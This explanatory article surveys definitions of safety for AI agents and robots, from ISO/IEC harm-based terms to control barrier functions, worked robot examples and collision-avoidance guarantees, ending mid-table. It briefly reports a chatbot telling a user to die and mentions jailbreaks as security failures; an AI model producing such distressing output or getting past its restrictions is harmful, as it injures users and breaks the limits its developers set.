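# Defining safety for AI agents: the agent's own stability and harm to others

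## What stable and safe mean, and for whom

In engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, or a language model that operates software tools on someone's behalf. People who build and study agents call them safe in two senses. In the first, the agent itself stays in good condition. For example, it stays upright, keeps its temperature steady or stays in its lane, and returns to normal after a disturbance. In the second, the agent poses no undue risk of injury to the people around it. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, usually expresses safety as a condition on the system under control, while standards for machinery and consumer products start from the risk of injury to people. Robotics and the study of learning agents have borrowed from both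 traditions, so "safe" can have either meaning in those fields.

The English word "safety" can mean protecting others from something, as in product safety, or protecting those named, as in workers' safety. Electropedia's *safety* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), warns in a note that the word's meaning changes, gradually or completely, with the words around it, and that many other languages have a single word for safety and security. The entry itself uses only the first sense, defining safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the unit in question.

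### States, equilibria and hazards

A state is a full description of a system at one moment, and the state space is the set of all the states it could be in. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, illustrates both with an oven, whose state is a single number, the temperature T. The oven drifts toward a resting temperature R at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

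dT/dt = −k(T − R), and therefore T(t) = R + (T(0) − R)e^(−kt),

where k is a positive constant. An oven that starts 130 degrees too cold is about 48 degrees too cold after a time 1/k and about 18 degrees too cold after 2/k. The temperature R is an equilibrium, a state in which the system remains once it is there. The heater shifts R, and a controller that supplies the right fraction of full power places R at the temperature the cook wants, say 200 degrees Fahrenheit. The oven is then stable in the control theorist's sense: it stays near the equilibrium if it starts near it, and over time it returns there.

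El Mabsout gives two possible meanings of "safe" for this oven. It could mean stable, so that the oven is unsafe whenever its temperature moves away from the target. Or it could mean that the temperature never reaches 400 degrees. That limit divides the state space into an acceptable part, called the safe set, and an unacceptable part. Control theorists usually call a system safe if it never leaves the safe set once it has started inside, a property named forward invariance. El Mabsout sets the limit at 400 degrees to protect the oven's internal components. The same survey also mentions ovens that burn down the house, and a designer worried about the house might choose a different limit. The mathematics would be identical, so you can't tell from the inequality T < 400 what or whom the limit is meant to protect.

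Safety engineers start from harm. Their basic terms come from *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC wrote for people who draft standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on whether anyone is exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether the harm can be avoided or limited. For a robot arm in a factory, the chance of injury depends on whether a worker stands within reach, whether the arm swings out, and whether the worker has time to step back. A description of the robot's own state can cover the arm's swing, but it leaves out where the worker is and whether they have time to move.

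A safe state is the condition a machine is designed to enter when something goes wrong, traditionally a standstill with the power off. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry written for electrical energy storage systems, defines such a system as being in a safe state if no conditions can occur that might lead to an intolerable risk. Stopping a machine does not guarantee this. A powered wheelchair that shuts down on a level crossing is in the traditional safe state, but its user is in great danger.

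A system can also create a hazard when no part has failed, because the design itself falls short. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency. In an example that fits this description, from Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), an image classifier misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The camera, computer and software may all be working as built, and a self-test for faults would find none. Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, also describes a wider difficulty with machine learning that he calls under-specificity, a gap between what people want from a system and the concrete specification engineers work from.

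### Safety relative to the agent

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do, gives an unusually clear definition of the first sense of safety. It defines the safety of a system A as A's avoidance of leaving "A's desired subset of the state space", and uses the same subset to define three more terms. Stability is the intrinsic tendency to return to the subset after a disturbance. Robustness means staying inside it despite disturbances. A catastrophic outcome for A is any state from which A can no longer return to the subset.

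The terms classify ordinary events quite well for a delivery robot whose desired states are those in which it is upright and charged. A robot that is shoved on the pavement and stays upright is robust. One that topples and rights itself is stable, though it was briefly unsafe. One that sinks in a canal has suffered a catastrophe. But the terms leave out any harm to a child standing where the robot toppled, unless the robot's desired states include the child being unhurt.

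The omission is more serious when the agent's desires are harmful. Suppose A is a computer worm whose desired states are those in which copies of it keep running on other people's machines. Under the definition, the worm is perfectly safe as long as nobody can remove it, deleting it completely would be a catastrophe, and anything that makes it safer makes everyone else worse off.

But Brcic and Yampolskiy leave A open. They define a state as the condition of the whole universe and a system as any non-empty part of it, so A need not be a machine. If A is humanity, safety means that the world stays within the states that humanity wants, and a catastrophe is a loss from which humanity cannot recover. That reading suits a survey concerned with AI safety, and it makes the definition protect people. A could also be a narrower system that combines people and a machine, such as a vehicle and its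 rider. This protects the rider, but the safety of a pedestrian, who is outside A, still depends on which states the pair desires.

If we read A as humanity, someone must say what humanity desires. Brcic and Yampolskiy remark, in discussing how systems can cooperate, that people lack consistent short-term and long-term values. They also write that control, the power to steer another system into the states one desires, is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves. This seems to conflict with their definition of safety as remaining among one's desired states. Under that definition, a person who gets what they want cannot have chosen unsafely, unless "desired" refers to something more stable than what the person wants at the moment.

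Brcic and Yampolskiy account for other parties' interests in their definition of alignment. They call a group of systems aligned when each gains at least as much from working together as it would if any of them acted self-interestedly. If a robot injures people, this may therefore be a failure of alignment between the robot and the people, or of the people's own safety, but it is not a failure of the robot's safety.

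### Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The first half matches the definition of safety in the first edition of Guide 51 (ISO/IEC, 1990), which took its wording from a general vocabulary of standards published in 1986. The 2014 edition has "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. The guide covers any product or system, and its definition names no source of harm. Habli adds one, counting only harm that comes from using AI, whether directly, as when software steers a car, or indirectly, as when a doctor follows an AI's bad recommendation.

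Neither wording mentions what the agent wants or whether it is in good condition. A robot can leave its normal operating range every day and still be safe on Habli's definition, if it does so where it can hurt no one. The agent's condition does matter under Guide 51 when the agent is a robot, because harm there includes damage to property and a robot is somebody's property. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more explicit, defining safety as freedom from, among other things, damage to or loss of equipment. A robot that tips over and snaps its own arm has therefore also caused harm in the second sense, though the loss falls on its owner.

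Brcic and Yampolskiy's A is either inside its desired set or outside it, and they associate safety with worst-case guarantees, which theorists model as a game against an ideal adversary. The ISO/IEC definition instead depends on risk, which comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is too much. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A safe product may still injure someone, since some risk always remains after every protective measure. Many people take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which the guide's drafters regard as a misunderstanding.

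Habli centres his account on who finds a risk unacceptable and what else bears on that judgement. He argues that acceptability is a social matter, that the people affected or their trusted representatives should take part in the decision, and that the discussion should cover how benefits and risks fall on different groups. For example, a delivery company may find the risk from its robots acceptable because it earns revenue from them, while pedestrians, who earn nothing from the robots, may judge the same risk differently.

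The guide recommends replacing "safe" and "safety", wherever possible, with a statement of the objective, so that a safety helmet becomes a protective helmet and a safe floor-covering becomes a slip-resistant one. Doing the same for agents would remove much of the confusion about them. "The robot is safe" could mean that the robot returns to upright after a push of a given strength or that it does not strike people within its reach. An engineer can test both of these more specific claims.

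### What counts as harm

A definition of safety based on harm covers only what it counts as harm. According to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), system safety for decades meant reducing physical harm to people and property, with environmental damage added later. Physical injury is relatively easy to observe and measure, almost everyone agrees that it is bad, and the machines of the 1950s to the 1980s could do little damage of other kinds. When safety engineers considered the mind, they mostly treated it as a cause of accidents, such as when a crowded cockpit display distracted a pilot.

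Fearnley and her co-authors, Habli among them, want the definition of safety to include psychological harm in its own right. They define it broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress. This doesn't make every chatbot unsafe, because they apply the usual test that a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable. In one of their cases, a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot about households led by grandparents, and it told the user to die. Another case concerns Dora, a voice assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients by telephone. An earlier study of Dora raised the possibility that clinicians would burn out faster if the assistant took all the easy cases and left them only the hard ones. In that scenario Dora works as intended, and the people at risk are the clinicians rather than the patients it talks to.

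They exclude systemic harm, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic institutions, from safety. One reason is practical: safety engineers identify, analyse and evaluate particular risks, and these methods work poorly for slow, indirect effects that also depend on politics and economics. The other is that including systemic harm would overload the concept. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that "safety" had come to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Systemic harms would belong to the larger question of whether an AI system is ethical, which requires safety but also more.

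The UK's AI Safety Institute took the opposite view in 2023, and counted bias and systemic discrimination among the matters relevant to safety. Habli's own paper of 2024 was also more generous, with a scope that ran from social bias to physical accidents. The narrower line is hard to hold in any case. Fearnley and colleagues mention systems that denied care to vulnerable families, falsely accused people of debt or led to wrongful arrests, and reasonably suppose that the victims suffered psychologically. With distress on the list, much of what they exclude as systemic can return one victim at a time. Their restriction is better understood as a claim about method, that a safety assessment should look for identifiable people with identifiable injuries, and as such it is persuasive. (How to put a number on harm so that a learning agent can avoid it is a further problem.)

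### Safety and security

Security is also confused with safety, and researchers distinguish the two in different ways. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish them by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and security as resilience against deliberate attack. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. If she is worried about random noise on the line, she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to see whether the message has changed. A checksum is useless against an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose, because the eavesdropper can compute a new one for the altered text. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key.

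Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, put more weight on the direction of harm. Safety typically concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. Qi and colleagues point out that this distinction helps with a dispute about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model past its built-in restrictions. Critics argue that the bomb-making advice obtained this way is too naive to endanger anyone. They may be right about the safety hazard, but the jailbreak is still a security failure because someone broke a restriction that was part of the system. Security researchers also prefer worst-case reasoning to estimates from past data, because a fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses can occur every time if an attacker controls the trigger.

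Intent and direction usually give the same answer, but not always. Electropedia's *security* (2013) reverses the definition of safety to cover unacceptable risk to the unit from outside, whether or not there is an attacker. A lightning strike on a robot's controller would then be a security matter, which Lin and colleagues would deny. If someone deliberately uses a sound, unhacked robot to injure a neighbour, the harm runs outward and so concerns safety by direction, yet Habli classes harm that someone intends and causes maliciously as a security event. Direction is the more useful guide to whose condition is at stake, with "security" kept for protection against deliberate attack.

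In this view, Brcic and Yampolskiy's "safety of A" looks much like security when A is a machine, because it protects the machine and assumes the strongest possible opponent. Such protection also helps other people when an intruder would otherwise turn the machine against them, as in Lin and colleagues' example of a hijacked car that crashes. It doesn't help them when the machine is harmful as built, like the medical system in the same paper that guards its data well but gives biased results.

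### Where the two kinds of safety meet and part

Whether an agent stays in its own acceptable condition is separate from whether anyone gets hurt, and all four combinations occur in ordinary life. The examples in the table are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| | Nobody is harmed | Someone is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent stays stable** | An oven holds 200 degrees while the bread bakes. | A car on simple cruise control holds its set speed and hits a person who has stepped into the road. |
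| **The agent does not stay stable** | A toy drone loses its balance and drops onto an empty lawn. | A self-balancing vehicle falls over and injures its rider. |

The columns record only what happened, but safety as Habli and Guide 51 define it also depends on the risk of harm. The drone hurt nobody because the lawn was empty. If the same fault would bring it down over a picnic, the risk may well be unacceptable.

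Cruise control hits the pedestrian because its controller is designed only to close the gap between actual and set speed, and it does this well. Making the controller more robust would only hold the speed more exactly. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about language models that plan and use tools. They use "robustness" to mean reliable performance under disturbances, which is often necessary for safety but never sufficient, because an agent can competently pursue an objective that nobody intended. Even a manoeuvre meant to stop a machine can belong in this cell, as when a robotaxi operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

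In a self-balancing vehicle, the agent's own stability and the safety of others look like the same thing. El Mabsout describes a Segway-type robot, which must keep correcting its tilt to stay upright. Under an unstable controller, the error grows with time and the vehicle may fall, harming the rider. Stability is therefore "often a safety criterion", according to the survey.

Let S be the set of states in which the vehicle is upright, and H the set of states in which nobody is being hurt. If every fall hurts the rider, H lies within S, and staying upright is necessary for safety. It is also sufficient if nobody can be hurt while the vehicle is upright, because S then lies within H. Both conditions hold when the only person at risk is a rider whose only danger is falling off, so the two sets are the same. Adding a pedestrian shrinks H but leaves S unchanged. The vehicle can now hit someone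 at full speed while remaining in S, the set of states its controller was built to maintain.

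## Stability and safe sets in control theory

Control theorists use one mathematical tool to prove that a system settles where it should and another to prove that it stays out of states it should avoid. Both start from an equation for how the system's state changes over time. An engineer could apply either tool to the states in which the self-balancing vehicle is upright or, if the equation also covers the pedestrian, to the states in which nobody is being hurt.

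### Lyapunov functions

The equation x' = f(x) describes how a system moves, where x is its state and x' is the state's rate of change. An equilibrium is stable, as the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defined it, if for every distance ε, however small, there is a starting distance r such that every path that begins within r of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if every path that begins close enough also approaches the equilibrium over time.

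In *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2020) give both definitions for a whole set of states, using the distance from x to the nearest point of the set. They also point out that attraction alone does not give stability. A path can move far away from the set before converging to it, and could harm someone along the way.

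To check these definitions directly, an engineer would have to solve the equation for every starting point. A Lyapunov function avoids this. It is a function V(x) that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path. The usual example is energy. A marble rolling in a bowl keeps losing energy to friction, so we know it will come to rest at the bottom without tracing its route. V doesn't have to be a physical energy, though. For the system x' = −x, we can take V = x². Then V' = 2x·x' = −2x² = −2V, so V and x both approach zero.

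Machines also have inputs, such as a motor's voltage. Control theorists often write x' = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the input, f(x) describes how the system drifts without it, and g(x) how strongly it acts. V is a control Lyapunov function if at every state some permitted input makes V fall fast enough that V' ≤ −γ(V), for some function γ that is zero at zero and increases from there.

### Barrier functions

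A designer states a safety requirement by choosing a function h(x) that is zero or positive in acceptable states and negative in all others. The safe set is C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe "with respect to the set C" if C is forward invariant, meaning that every path that starts in C stays in C.

The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the basic test for this in the 1940s. As long as h has a non-zero slope at the edge of C, the set is invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point of the edge. The test covers only the edge, and a controller built on it may do nothing until the last moment and then switch abruptly. Later researchers required that h never fall anywhere in C, which is far too strict, because it forbids a system from ever moving closer to the edge than it already is. Control barrier functions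 relax this. The function h is a control barrier function if for every state x there is a permitted input u with

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here L_f h(x) is the rate at which h changes because of the system's own drift, and L_g h(x)·u is the rate at which the input changes it. Their sum is h', the total rate of change of h. The function α is increasing and has α(0) = 0; the simplest choice is α(h) = ch, with c a positive constant. The condition limits how fast the system can approach the edge of C. Deep inside C, h can fall quickly; near the edge it can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all. With α(h) = ch, the condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−ct). If h(0) > 0, this lower bound shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, so h stays positive.

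If the system is outside C, then h is negative, −α(h) is positive, and the condition forces h to rise. This makes the safe set asymptotically stable as well as invariant. Ames and colleagues value this because noise and modelling errors push real machines out of their safe sets. They also report a converse. If C is closed and bounded, h again has a non-zero slope at the edge, and some controller can keep the system inside C, then h satisfies the barrier condition throughout C for a suitable α.

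### Safety and liveness

The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety in 1977 for proofs that programs are correct. A safety property holds if nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. In a 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues match safety with invariance, since a path that stays in the safe set C never reaches the bad states outside it. They match liveness with asymptotic stability, since the system eventually reaches its equilibrium. They argue that, on this reading, control theory has given liveness much more attention than safety.

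Asymptotic stability does not fit this distinction exactly. It requires the system to stay near the equilibrium, which is a claim about what never happens, and to converge to it, which is a claim about something good happening eventually, although most systems approach the equilibrium without reaching it. The distinction is still useful in practice because a single moment outside C disproves a claim of safety, while a robot that has not yet reached its goal may still get there.

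"Good" and "bad" have no meaning until someone defines them. In control theory, the designer defines them by writing down h, much as someone has to choose the desired states in Brcic and Yampolskiy's "safety of A".

### A robot and a person on a line

Suppose a robot moves along a line and its controller sets its velocity directly, so x' = u, with x in metres and time in seconds. It starts at x = 5 and has a job to do at 0. The controller u = −x gives x(t) = 5e^(−t), and 0 is asymptotically stable, with Lyapunov function V = x². A person working near the far end asks that the robot stay at x ≥ 3. This stabilizing controller takes the robot past x = 3 after ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51 seconds, at 3 metres per second, and on towards 0.

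Now let h(x) = x − 3. The robot has no drift, so L_f h = 0, and L_g h = 1. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ −(x − 3).

At x = 5 this permits an approach at up to 2 metres per second, while the original controller commands 5. The original command exceeds the limit by 3 metres per second at every position. If the robot always uses the nearest permitted velocity, its motion therefore follows x' = −(x − 3) from the start, which gives the path x(t) = 3 + 2e^(−t). It reaches 4.2 after 0.51 seconds and is about 10 centimetres from the line after three seconds. It never crosses the line, so the person is protected, but it also never reaches its job, and V approaches 9 instead of 0.

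The choice of α affects how the robot moves. With α(h) = 10h, it follows its original command until x ≈ 3.33, then brakes very hard from about 3.3 metres per second. It still never crosses the line, so by the proof's standard it is just as safe as the gentler robot, although a person watching might consider it less safe. The older rule that h must never fall would have kept the robot at x = 5. The conflict comes from the goal's location. If the goal were at x = 4, the controller u = −(x − 4) would satisfy u ≥ −(x − 3) everywhere, and the robot could reach its goal without crossing the line.

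### How the quadratic program ranks the objectives

Engineers need a rule that a computer can apply many times a second, whether or not the objectives conflict. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, supply one in the form of a quadratic program, a problem in which a computer minimises a quadratic cost subject to linear inequalities. In a simple version, the computer picks the input u and an extra number δ to

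minimise ½u² + pδ²

subject to L_f V + L_g V·u ≤ −γ(V) + δ

and L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −α(h).

The first inequality requires progress towards the goal, and δ measures how far progress may fall short of the required rate. The weight p penalizes any shortfall. Engineers call an inequality that can be relaxed this way a soft constraint. The barrier inequality is a hard constraint, because it contains no δ and so allows no shortfall.

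With V = x², γ(V) = 2V and p = 1, the robot's progress inequality at x = 5 is 10u ≤ −50 + δ, and its barrier inequality is u ≥ −2. Without δ the program would have no solution, because u would have to be at most −5 and at least −2. With δ, the solution is u = −2 and δ = 30. At x = 3 the solution is u = 0 and δ = 18, so the robot stays put. Raising p to a million would increase the penalty on the shortfall δ, but the robot still would not move past 3.

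Earlier methods for combining the two kinds of function gave no controller when the objectives conflicted. Ames and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows for a car in front. The set speed goes into V and the following distance into h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap in metres and v is the car's own speed in metres per second. The 1.8v term comes from the drivers' "half the speedometer" rule, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. In simulation, a car set to 22 metres per second started 150 metres behind one travelling at 10 metres per second. It held its set speed when the gap allowed and otherwise slowed to match the car ahead.

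A simpler program serves as a safety filter, replacing the command of any existing controller, even an unsafe one, with the closest command that satisfies the barrier condition. Engineers can add such a filter to a controller they did not design. The robot on the line in effect used one when it took the nearest permitted velocity.

### When stability implies safety

An asymptotically stable set is forward invariant, as Ames and colleagues note in their 2016 paper. When the set is closed, this follows from the definition of stability. A path that starts in the set is at distance zero from it, so stability keeps the path within ε of the set for every positive ε. Its distance from the set therefore stays zero, and because the set is closed, the path never leaves.

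A stable controller is always safe with respect to some set, because V only falls and a path can never leave a region of the form V ≤ c. The original controller u = −x keeps a robot that starts within 5 metres of its goal within that distance, so it is safe with respect to the set of positions from −5 to 5. It is unsafe with respect to x ≥ 3. Some work on learning agents defines safe states as those from which a controller can return to its equilibrium. Safety in this sense does not establish that the controller stays within a set chosen for another reason, such as preventing harm to others.

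The link also holds in the other direction if the system has some margin for error. Suppose a steady push, such as a slope in the floor, adds −0.2 to the filtered robot's velocity. The robot then crosses the person's line and settles at 2.8. The system was safe only if its equation was exactly right. By contrast, a system is robustly safe if no disturbance up to a given size can drive it from its starting states into the unsafe ones. Liu (2020) proves in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* that, under mild technical conditions, every robustly safe system has a barrier function built from a Lyapunov function.

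Making the filter aim the robot at 3.5 instead of 3 gives a simple example of the construction. The robot starts anywhere from 4 to 5, and disturbances of up to 0.2 in either direction act on its velocity. It can get arbitrarily close to 3.3 but not pass it, so the states it can reach, together with the endpoint 3.3, form the interval from 3.3 to 5. Let V be the squared distance from x to that interval. If the robot is slightly outside the interval, it moves back toward it despite the disturbances, so V falls and the interval is asymptotically stable. The function B = 0.04 − V is positive on the interval, negative for all x below 3.1, and increasing over time wherever it equals zero. B is therefore a barrier function certifying that the robot stays more than 3 metres along the line.

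Liu's general proof shows by contradiction that the reachable set is always stable in this way. Suppose a path began just outside the reachable set and ended far from it, under disturbances slightly weaker than the system can tolerate. The unused disturbance strength would be enough to steer a path from inside the set to the same distant point. That point would then be reachable and so belong to the set, which contradicts its being far from the set.

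Meng and colleagues treat systems that must settle at a target and avoid unsafe states on the way. They prove that, for a bounded target that lies apart from the unsafe states, a single smooth Lyapunov function can establish both properties. Such a function exists, on a region that contains the starting states and the target but no unsafe states, if and only if the target is asymptotically stable and every path from the starting states approaches it safely. Their result is slightly weaker for systems that only have to reach the target and remain there, because this does not require the target to be stable. The proof does not provide a method for finding the function. No such function could exist for the robot whose job was at 0, because its target lies among the states the person has ruled out. A permitted target can also be impossible to reach safely, if every route to it crosses a forbidden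 region.

### The same proof for a motor

In all these results, the function h must be smooth, its slope must be nonzero at the edge of the safe set, and some permitted input must satisfy the barrier condition. The theorems do not restrict what h measures. Liu remarks that safety requirements "can be specified rather arbitrarily by a designer".

The robot's equations still apply if x instead stands for the motor's thermal margin, measured in tens of degrees below the temperature at which its insulation fails, with time in minutes. The margin starts at 50 degrees. A controller that maximizes the motor's work uses up the margin according to x' = −x. The motor's manufacturer requires a margin of at least 30 degrees, so h(x) = x − 3 as before. Without the filter, the margin falls below this limit after 0.51 minutes. With the filter's constraint, u ≥ −(x − 3), it settles at the limit and never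 falls below it.

The example is invented, and a real motor would need a more complicated equation, but every step of the earlier proof still holds, so the robot is safe with respect to C. This is true whether the room is empty or the robot is crushing someone against a wall, because the equations don't include anyone's position.

One published example of a set of this kind comes from an experiment that Ames and colleagues describe in the 2019 survey. Engineers rebuilt a Ninebot Segway and defined its safe operation as not tipping over, expressed as a tilt of at most 15 degrees. When the original controller called for larger tilts, the robot stayed within the limit only if the filter was running. With the filter, it also stayed upright after a kick. The engineers also limited its speed to 5 metres per second, but none of their limits concerned pedestrians in its path.

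Another experiment in the survey used six small robots that had to monitor an area for longer than their simulated batteries would last. Each robot had to keep enough energy to reach a charging station, which the researchers called survivability, and keep a minimum distance from other robots, which they called safety. They combined these requirements by taking the smallest of the separate h functions, which is positive only if all of them are. Monitoring the area was the soft constraint. Survivability and safety had the same status in the calculation, so a flat battery and a collision were equally unacceptable. If a robot could reach its charger only by passing too close to another robot, the combined condition might have no solution, and the designer would have to choose which requirement to relax.

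The choice of h matters more when protecting people conflicts with protecting the machine. Suppose a designer puts the motor's temperature in h and treats distance from people as part of the robot's performance, in V. A person steps into the robot's path, and avoiding them would take enough current to overheat the motor. The quadratic program limits the current and lets δ grow, so the motor stays cool and the robot hits the person. The program has still put "safety" first, because it prioritizes whatever the designer has written into h.

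### Putting people into h

The designer can put the person in h, as we did at first. This works rather well in adaptive cruise control, where the following distance protects the people in both cars, and the proof covers them because the distance is part of the state. But the method then requires a good deal of information about things outside the machine.

In the cruise-control example, the state includes the gap, measured by an onboard radar, and both cars' speeds. The model treats the cars as points on a straight line, with equations for the gap, the engine's force and air resistance. The first version of the controller had no limits on braking, and the simulated car exceeded the usual bounds for comfortable acceleration and braking. Ames and colleagues then added braking limits and worked out a smaller safe set from which the car can always brake in time, which required a limit on how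 sharply the car in front could slow down. The guarantee covers only a single pair of cars, and a long line of them can still amplify a disturbance.

A person on foot is harder to describe. Let q be the person's position on the robot's line, with the robot on the positive side, and require x − q ≥ 3. Then h = x − q − 3 and h' = u − q', so the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ q' − (x − q − 3).

When the robot and the person are exactly 3 metres apart, the inequality requires the robot to back away at least as fast as the person approaches. If the person walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second and the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, no permitted input satisfies the inequality, so h is not a control barrier function and the proof fails. The expression x − q − 3 still describes what the person asked for, but the robot can't keep that distance from someone who keeps approaching faster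 than it can retreat. Some designers therefore promise less, for instance that the robot will already be at rest if contact occurs.

The barrier condition also contains q', the person's velocity, which the robot has to measure or bound. If the designer assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres per second, the proof covers people walking but not a child running down a corridor. Assuming 8 metres per second would cover almost everyone, but many robots would then have no permitted input, or would have to stay too far from people to be useful.

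Limits on the machine itself are easier to handle. Ames and colleagues describe a method in which the designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and predicts the path it would produce from each state. The value of h at each state is the smallest safety margin along that path. The resulting safe set is smaller, but the machine can stay inside it. If people are nearby, the prediction also has to include what they do during the manoeuvre.

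### When the state is uncertain

Even with a good model, the robot only has an estimate of where the person is. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) point out in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that a barrier function requires the true state. Suppose the person stands still and the first robot's sensors overstate its position x by 20 centimetres. The controller applies the barrier condition to the estimate, so the robot crosses the line at x = 3 and settles at x = 2.8, although its logged position never falls below 3.

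Nanayakkara and colleagues add a safety term to the right-hand side of the barrier condition. The term grows with L_g h, which measures how strongly the input affects h, because a mistaken input affects h just as strongly. For the robot on the line, L_g h is always 1, so the term is a constant c and the condition becomes u ≥ −(x̂ − 3) + c, where x̂ is the estimated position. With c = 0.2, the robot settles at exactly 3 despite the error. In general, they prove that the system stays in the original safe set for small errors, and that for larger errors, up to a limit, it stays in an inflated set h ≥ −ξ, where ξ depends on the size of the error.

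The researchers tested the method in simulation on a wheeled robot in a corridor that extended 1 unit to either side of its centre line. The robot's reference path led outside the corridor, and the errors in its estimated position were chosen to make it look safer than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed at an error of only 0.1, while the robust versions kept the robot inside up to a larger error. With the strongest settings and small errors, however, the robot stayed close to the middle of the corridor instead of following the path. Very strong settings can even be counterproductive, since they make the controller react sharply to small changes in the estimate.

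An engineer can build this controller without knowing how large the errors will be, whereas an earlier method needs a bound in advance. But finding out which set the controller protects still requires a bound, and this may be the hardest number to obtain when the errors are in estimates of where people are. If a camera system fails to detect someone, it gives no position estimate whose error could be bounded. Many such systems are neural networks, and *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that control theory's methods of safety analysis are hard to transfer directly to learned systems because those methods rely on explicit equations.

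How reassuring an inflated set is depends on whether the original set protected the agent or other people. If h is the motor's thermal margin, a small ξ lets the motor run a few degrees hotter than its manufacturer recommends. If h is the clearance between a robot arm and someone's head, and the designer put the edge of the safe set at the point of contact, any positive ξ allows the arm to hit them.

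## When a robot that has stopped counts as safe

A robot that is guaranteed to be stopped when a collision happens won't run anyone over, but this guarantee does little to protect a cyclist who comes round a corner and finds it in the cycle lane. To do better, a designer has to decide how much room the robot must leave for other people and which collisions count as someone else's fault.

### Inevitable collision states

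According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on robots in changing surroundings, researchers most commonly define safe navigation geometrically, requiring that the robot's body never overlap an obstacle. This definition misses cases where the robot has not yet touched anything but can no longer avoid a crash. Suppose a robot on a straight track is moving at 2 metres per second (m/s), can brake at 2 m/s², and is half a metre from a wall. It needs one metre to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever its controller does. In 2004, Fraichard and Asama described such situations as inevitable collision states, in which a collision eventually happens however the robot moves. A robot outside these states can still avoid a collision, so a designer could take the remaining states as the safe set and require the robot to stay within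 it, a property called forward invariance.

In *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*, a 2009 article about a self-driving car at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, Maček, Vasquez and colleagues explain why no robot can be certain of staying out of these states. To check a state fully, the robot would have to know its whole surroundings and everything that will ever move in them, but its sensors cover only part of the scene and its predictions hold for a limited time. The car's planner treats the edge of its field of view as an object that might move in any direction up to some maximum speed. This helps with hidden objects, but not with what happens after the predictions run out.

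Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, also consider it impossible to guarantee absolute safety, in which no collision ever happens whatever others do. Both groups settle for passive safety, which counts a state as safe if at least one braking manoeuvre from it avoids any collision until the robot has stopped. Maček and colleagues' planner tests a sample of braking manoeuvres against the predicted paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and rejects the state if none of them avoids a collision.

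Maček and colleagues also recognized that a passively safe robot may drive onto a railway track if it has time to stop before a train reaches it, even though the train may not be able to stop before hitting the robot. They therefore defined a stronger level, passive friendly safety, which requires that the robot be at rest before any collision and that the other party have had time to stop. This only makes sense if the others are "friendly", meaning that they try to avoid collisions, and the designer also needs to know something about how quickly they can brake. In the article, the group reported results only from simulation.

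### Four guarantees and what they assume

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues turned these ideas into mathematical models and proved that a type of controller satisfies them. The controller follows the dynamic window algorithm, which repeatedly chooses a curved path on which the robot could still stop before reaching an obstacle. The proofs cover four guarantees.

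| Guarantee | What the controller ensures | What the model assumes about others | Who is to blame for a remaining collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Static safety** | The robot never touches an obstacle. | Obstacles never move. | The robot, so the proof has to rule out every collision. |
| **Passive safety** | The robot touches nothing while it is moving. | Nobody exceeds a known top speed. | Whoever runs into the robot at rest. |
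| **Passive friendly safety** | As for passive safety, and others have room to stop once the robot has stopped. | A known top speed, minimum braking power and maximum reaction time. | Whoever had room to stop and did not. |
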